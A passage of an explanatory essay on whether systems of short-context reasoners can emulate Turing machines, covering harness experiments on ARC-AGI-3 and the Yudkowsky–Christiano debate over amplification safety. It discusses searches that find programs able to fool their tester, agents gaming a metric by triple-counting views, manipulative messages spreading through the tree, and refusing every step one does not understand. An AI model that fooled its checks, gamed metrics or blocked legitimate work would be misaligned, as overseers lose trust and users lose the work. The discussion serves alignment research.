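Some of the rise from 0% may come from the new format. According to Wang's notes on an early run that scored zero, DeepSeek had found the answers but had not written them in the required format. With one run of 20 questions each, small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a 25-fold slowdown on a task the model could already do.

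Training can make nesting more reliable. Yang and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to evaluate positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board, using the complete searches of an exact solver. In the recursive version, each call looked at one position and received only "win" or "lose" from the calls below it. On searches longer than any in training, this model reproduced the solver's whole search in 38.5% of cases, compared with 5.6% for a model that could erase old reasoning and keep summaries, and 1% for one that wrote the search in a single context. On positions like those in training, all three named the right winner at least 96% of the time. The recursive model backed its answer with a valid search in 97% of cases, the model that kept summaries in 91%, and the single-context model in 82%. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut, because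 the board is small and there are only two possible answers.

This comes closer to emulation than the other systems, because the model follows a fixed procedure and each context holds only what one step needs. The failure rate on long searches is still above 60%, though these runs did not use voting.

### What the next context receives

Two experiments with the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how much the handover matters when a model has to find out what to do. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The harness, the program that connects a model to a game, determines what the model remembers from one move to the next.

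OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes low scores by its model GPT-5.6 Sol to the original harness. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

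OpenAI was testing its own model with its own settings, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a similar effect in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the system condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817.

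Those two scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. At the "high" setting, the Standard harness scored 54.8% and cost $40,705, while the Provider Adapter harness scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. Across the 167 combinations of game and setting that the model solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, and ARC Prize found they were about 3.7 times faster overall.

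Astra's visible notes were fairly careful. One recorded the turn and the player's coordinates, inventory and facing direction, much like the configuration of a Turing machine. But the model did far better when it also kept the reasoning behind its notes. Neither experiment shows how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from summarising old material, because the published comparisons change both at once.

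The result is evidence about notes in an unfamiliar task, but it provides little evidence about emulation. A player who doesn't yet know the rules can't tell which observations will matter later, so any short note may leave out an important one. In an emulation, the next reasoner needs only the configuration, so keeping the previous reasoner's thoughts would add tokens without adding useful information.

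### How much slowdown is tolerable

A program finishes the run in 0.24 seconds, so a chain that takes 546 days is about 200 million times slower. The fastest chain in the cost table takes 17 days, which is still about six million times slower than the program. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that the slowdown a project could tolerate was closer to 20 to 1 than 1,000,000 to 1, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was nearly hopeless.

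They were discussing a complete scheme for building safe AI, which would have to compete with AI that others build less carefully. Christiano's plan included distillation, so they were concerned with the cost of the finished, trained system relative to its rivals, and nobody proposed running a Turing machine by hand as a product. That relative cost depends on how well the training works. It can't be estimated from the cost of an untrained chain, except for computations whose steps the trained model can't skip.

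## Arguments over what the emulation shows about short-context reasoning

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the emulation as an objection to Paul Christiano's plan. He described agents who each run for one day in total, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

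Hessian-free optimisation is a way of training neural networks. Ordinary training uses first derivatives, which give the direction in which the network's error falls. Second derivatives show how quickly the slope of the error changes, but a network with a million parameters has 10^12 of them. Hessian-free optimisation gets the second-derivative information it needs without writing them all out. Yudkowsky admitted that the example was a little out of date. He chose it because, unlike acceleration, it has no everyday metaphor good enough to design with, and someone who doesn't know calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

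Yudkowsky doesn't doubt that such agents can run any program. He fears that this is the only way they could get that far.

### The Chinese Room and the dog

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible Chinese replies, although the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even if the man can't. He instead draws the lesson that any favourite dish the man has doesn't influence the restaurant orders that leave the room.

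Christiano had told Yudkowsky that, before any training compresses it, a large version of the scheme might consist of people who live for a day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He also compared the agents to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, whose good nature would not affect whether the program it ran was for curing a disease or building a weapon.

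The argument has five steps:

1. No agent can understand calculus-based engineering within its day.
2. Executing a program doesn't require understanding it, so the agents could still produce such engineering by running a suitable program.
3. An agent's good intentions affect only the things that the agent understands.
4. The agents' good intentions therefore have no effect on what the program does.
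5. Unless the agents can reach the result in some way that they do understand, their goodness gives no reason to trust it.

Yudkowsky also considered letting the agents break the rules when their conscience tells them to. The six-step machine shows why this doesn't help. Suppose the fifth reasoner objects to the machine and writes a 0 where the rule requires a 1, but otherwise follows the rule. The machine still halts at the sixth step, but with three 1s instead of four. The reasoner has changed the answer with no way of knowing whether three is better than four.

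The first step is the weakest. It is plausible for one agent working alone, but agents can also share the understanding, as members of a research group do. People mainly disagree about whether agents can share it when each has only a day.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said that his case for safety didn't depend on such a guarantee. In his view, a system becomes harmful because something in it optimises for a harmful result. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them into a more capable system without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation together, and that the scheme fails if they do.

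One commenter called this self-deception, because even ordinary people who work for others have reasons to serve themselves. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and had not claimed to have done so. He said it could return if people optimised deliberately to keep up with competitors, if ideas spread through the tree because they were good at spreading, or if some people pursued harmful ends in some situations.

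The result can go wrong even if nobody in the system is malicious. Suppose the owners of a video site want more revenue. One group of agents decides that more views would bring it in, and another group is told only to raise the number of views. The second group finds that it can do this by counting every view three times. Both groups have done what they were asked, but revenue hasn't changed.

Christiano's second reply was that the disagreement is about whether thought can be decomposed, and that experiments on simple, concrete tasks are the way to settle it. He would not attempt Hessian-free optimisation, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought tasks within reach could look even harder to him than that one, but he wasn't sure which ones Yudkowsky would count as hard.

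In the same discussion, someone on Christiano's side predicted that people with moderate training could probably learn to break such problems into tiny pieces in a "fair" way, without acting as mere transistors, and that good demonstrations might come within one or two years. Asked two years later, the forecaster thought good demonstrations had not appeared, even for physics questions much easier than the original example, and described progress as reasonable but much slower than hoped. The forecaster had learned more about people, institutions and getting things done than about decomposition. That is weak evidence for Yudkowsky, since an experiment can be late for many reasons, but the burden of proof was on those who expected the demonstrations.

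More recent experiments with language models have mostly tested whether short calls can carry out a method they are given. In the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment, the prompt supplied the strategy, so the models were doing what Yudkowsky's dog does. The small multiplication experiment by Meyerson and colleagues is closer to the test Christiano wanted, but it can't show that short calls would find a method that isn't already well known.

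### How long a thought has to be

Another commenter tried to find how short a turn can get before people are following steps without understanding them. The commenter thought that 100,000 scientists working in sequence for a week each could probably match one scientist working for a year, because a week is long enough to spend a day or two learning what earlier scientists found and then add to it. The commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless the ten million acted as "human transistors". Ten million turns of ten minutes add up to about 190 years, so the objection is to the length of each turn rather than the total time.

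Christiano replied that people can divide knowledge as well as work. He gave the example of a theory defined by two constraints, where a different person represents each one. A third person can then reason about "whatever satisfies both" without seeing either constraint, much as a reasoner can pass on a pointer without opening it. He argued that anything people can write down formally, including calculus, can be divided in this way. On this view, intuition mainly helps people reach conclusions faster than they would by following the formal rules.

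He saw two difficulties. One is that some skills exist only in a person's brain, because the person acquired them by practice. A translator, for example, may not be able to say why one phrase sounds right. The tree can't extract such a skill through short questions and would have to learn it again from data. This would not matter much if the tree had a good general way to learn from data.

The other difficulty is creative insight. A tree can replace it by generating a huge number of proposals and testing each one, but such powerful optimisation may find a proposal that fools the tester. Christiano answered that judging a proposal may be easier to decompose than inventing one. If so, a large tree could examine each proposal much more carefully than the search that produced it. He presented this as a hope that still needed investigation.

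Another commenter doubted that the state of a hard problem can be compressed enough to hand over. A scientist might need the whole week to learn what others had done, leaving the next scientist in the same position. The relay players with the ten-page document had a smaller version of this problem. Christiano asked for specific examples of scientific understanding that can't be divided among people. The request is reasonable, because the commenter's argument would also apply to ordinary science if nobody could learn a field in a reasonable time.

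### Running, finding and understanding a program

The emulation proofs are often used to support three claims. One is that a system of short-context reasoners can run any program. The proofs establish this if the reasoners have reliable storage and can make enough calls.

Another claim is that the system can find the program it needs. Supporters of Christiano's plan sometimes argue that hard insights are chains of easy ones, so any reasoner that can emulate arbitrary Turing machines can reach any insight if it thinks for long enough. One of them estimated that a person with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in about two billion years, a figure reached by multiplying 2,000 years by 100 three times. If each person worked for one day, that would take about 730 billion people.

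If a problem's answers are easy to check, a machine that can run any program can also search for one that solves the problem. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter programs more time, and checks each output. It solves the problem whenever some program does, but it takes about 2^n times as long as the best program, where n is that program's length in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, about the length of 125 characters of text, the factor is about 10^301, so in practice someone still has to find the program by understanding the problem.

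Yudkowsky made a related point about how the system would know it was getting better. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by looking ahead through possible moves, and the rules of Go determined who had won. He contrasted it with an imaginary network that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, but can evaluate its moves only by its own estimates. Repeatedly training the network to imitate its longer runs would stop helping once those estimates stopped changing. Christiano agreed that his scheme can do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he thought that people, even with little time each, would eventually reach good enough answers. The proofs don't address this disagreement, because they assume that the person at the top already knows the program.

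A search that finds programs by testing them also brings back the problem of safety. Yudkowsky's example is a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. The search accepts programs with or without such extra behavior, and nobody in the system knows how any of them work.

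The remaining claim is that the system understands what it runs. The emulation doesn't settle this, because Searle and Yudkowsky can agree on every step of a run and still disagree about whether the Chinese room understands Chinese. Safety depends more on the narrower question of whether the people in the system can find out what the program is doing and stop it. A chain that executes a supplied rule table gives them no way to do this. A tree that worked out the method itself might, because its members would have recorded why they chose each part.

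### What a proof by simulation is worth

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised a milder objection in the comments on Hubinger's first set of proofs. He sees such proofs as illustrations of how a scheme could outperform a human. He found Hubinger's less compelling because they simulate Turing machines, and he doesn't expect any of the schemes to work that way in practice.

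He preferred the proof for debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In that proof, the debaters narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check. For example, suppose one debater claims that the six-step machine gets from its starting configuration to state A, with the head at cell −2 and the tape 0111, in four steps. The debater has to name the configuration after two steps, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. The debater then names the configuration in the middle of that half, the opponent chooses again, and the judge checks the one remaining step against the rule table.

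If a debater splits a false claim about the run at any middle configuration, at least one half is false, so an opponent who knows the run can always lead the judge to the error. An honest debater can defend every part of a true claim. Settling a disagreement about the 47-million-step run would take 26 rounds, provided the judge can read the configurations.

This is also roughly how people hope debate will work on ordinary questions, with each side pointing to the weakest part of the other's case. The emulation proof doesn't resemble practical use in this way, since nobody expects a useful tree of assistants to work by moving a head along a tape. But the debate proof needs a debater who knows the machine's run, so it assumes that someone has already done the computation that the emulation divides among its calls.

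Hubinger defended his proofs as analogies, and Shah partly agreed. Shah compared them to a proof that a learning algorithm would reach the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. Those conditions never hold, but he trusts an algorithm more if its designers started with such a proof and then adapted the algorithm for practical use.

The comparison works less well for the emulation. A convergence proof covers the same learning process that people later run, but assumes better conditions. Hubinger's proofs show only that one strategy exists, and people who want to preserve human judgment would rather avoid it. The proofs are good evidence against the idea that a tree of short-lived people is too weak to do long computations, but they are not evidence that the tree would do good research.

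### Instructing people not to run arbitrary machines

Hubinger suggested avoiding the strategy. He thought there was a strong case that training a model to imitate HCH would be safe, because HCH is only a group of people. He was fairly sceptical of the worries about HCH, as long as the people could be told not to do things like run arbitrary Turing machines.

One commenter mostly agreed but thought the argument depended heavily on this condition. The commenter noted that human society is also only a group of people, and it often does things that no intelligent individual would have decided on.

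Another objection was to versions of the scheme that keep messages very short because a long message could contain a manipulative argument that corrupts its reader and spreads to others. If messages are that short, it is unclear how the tree could do anything complicated without running arbitrary machines. There would also be so few possible messages that people could write down the right response to each one beforehand. This lookup table would replace the people in the tree, and the system's safety would depend on whoever wrote it.

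Hubinger replied that this made the tree less useful, not less safe. The commenter answered that safety is then trivial, because people told to answer only simple arithmetic questions form a perfectly safe tree. Hubinger accepted the point and said he expected carefully instructed people to be more likely to fall short in ability than in safety. He also thought they would need to see longer messages. This much more modest claim leaves open whether the instructed tree could do Yudkowsky's example.

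The instruction doesn't quite contradict Hubinger's proofs. A person who runs a program she understands isn't running an arbitrary machine, so she could still use the emulation for long division or for checking a proof. But the guarantee would then cover only problems that can be solved by a program someone in the tree understands. The theorem that strong HCH can decide every decidable problem has no such restriction.

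The people would also have to be able to recognise what the instruction forbids. A reasoner who receives state A, the symbol 0, two pointers and the rule "write 1, move right, go to B" could be executing the first step of either the six-step machine or the 47-million-step machine, since both have that rule. Seeing the whole rule table would be of limited help. The 47-million-step machine has only ten rules, but it took a computer-checked proof to show that it holds the record for its size. More generally, Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its output has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

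A forbidden step also looks like ordinary work. A person who adds two long numbers column by column remembers whether to carry a 1, reads two digits, writes one digit and moves left. This procedure is a small Turing machine with two working states. Unlike the machine, the person knows what addition is for, but that knowledge isn't in any single step.

Refusing everything one doesn't understand would be safer, and a participant in the discussion suggested something similar for related schemes. A sceptical human judge would quickly discard answers they didn't understand, and automatic checks would reject anything outside a defined safe class. The participant also warned that it could take a lot of alignment research to find restrictions precise enough to follow yet loose enough for a highly capable system. That seems right, because a reasoner who refuses every step whose purpose she can't see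 would also refuse most of the steps in a legitimate long calculation.

### Letting the reasoners look at the whole computation

Ought describes a "reflect" command that could help. It gives a worker a pointer to the whole tree of questions and answers, which she can pass to other workers to examine. It is meant for failures that nobody can see locally, where every worker does something sensible but the combined result is wrong. The tree can include the questions above the worker as well as those below her, so a worker who doesn't know whether to answer in square feet or square metres can have others look up what the answer is for.

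One of Ought's sample questions is whether any part of the computation explicitly searched through more than a million possibilities. Levin's procedure would fail this test if its list of programs were long enough and written out openly. A chain that emulates a machine would pass, even if the machine were doing the same search on its tape, because each call looks up only one rule. To detect the emulation, the workers would have to ask a different question, such as how many calls only looked up a rule. In the 47-million-step run, almost any random sample of a hundred calls would contain only such lookups, so the workers could easily see that they were running a machine.

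They could then enforce Hubinger's instruction after the fact by discarding the answer before anyone acts on it. This works if the tree does nothing but answer questions. However, it rejects harmless long calculations along with dangerous ones. To tell them apart, the workers have to find out what the emulated program does, and each worker can see only a small part of the record.

Ought raises this difficulty itself. Understanding a large computation through many small views is probably hard for the same reasons as solving any complex problem this way. With that ability, the system could repair its other failures, but it may need the ability before it can make the repairs. In Yudkowsky's example, agents who know only algebra would have to recognise from the record that the machine was designing a way to train neural networks, and then judge whether anyone should use that method.
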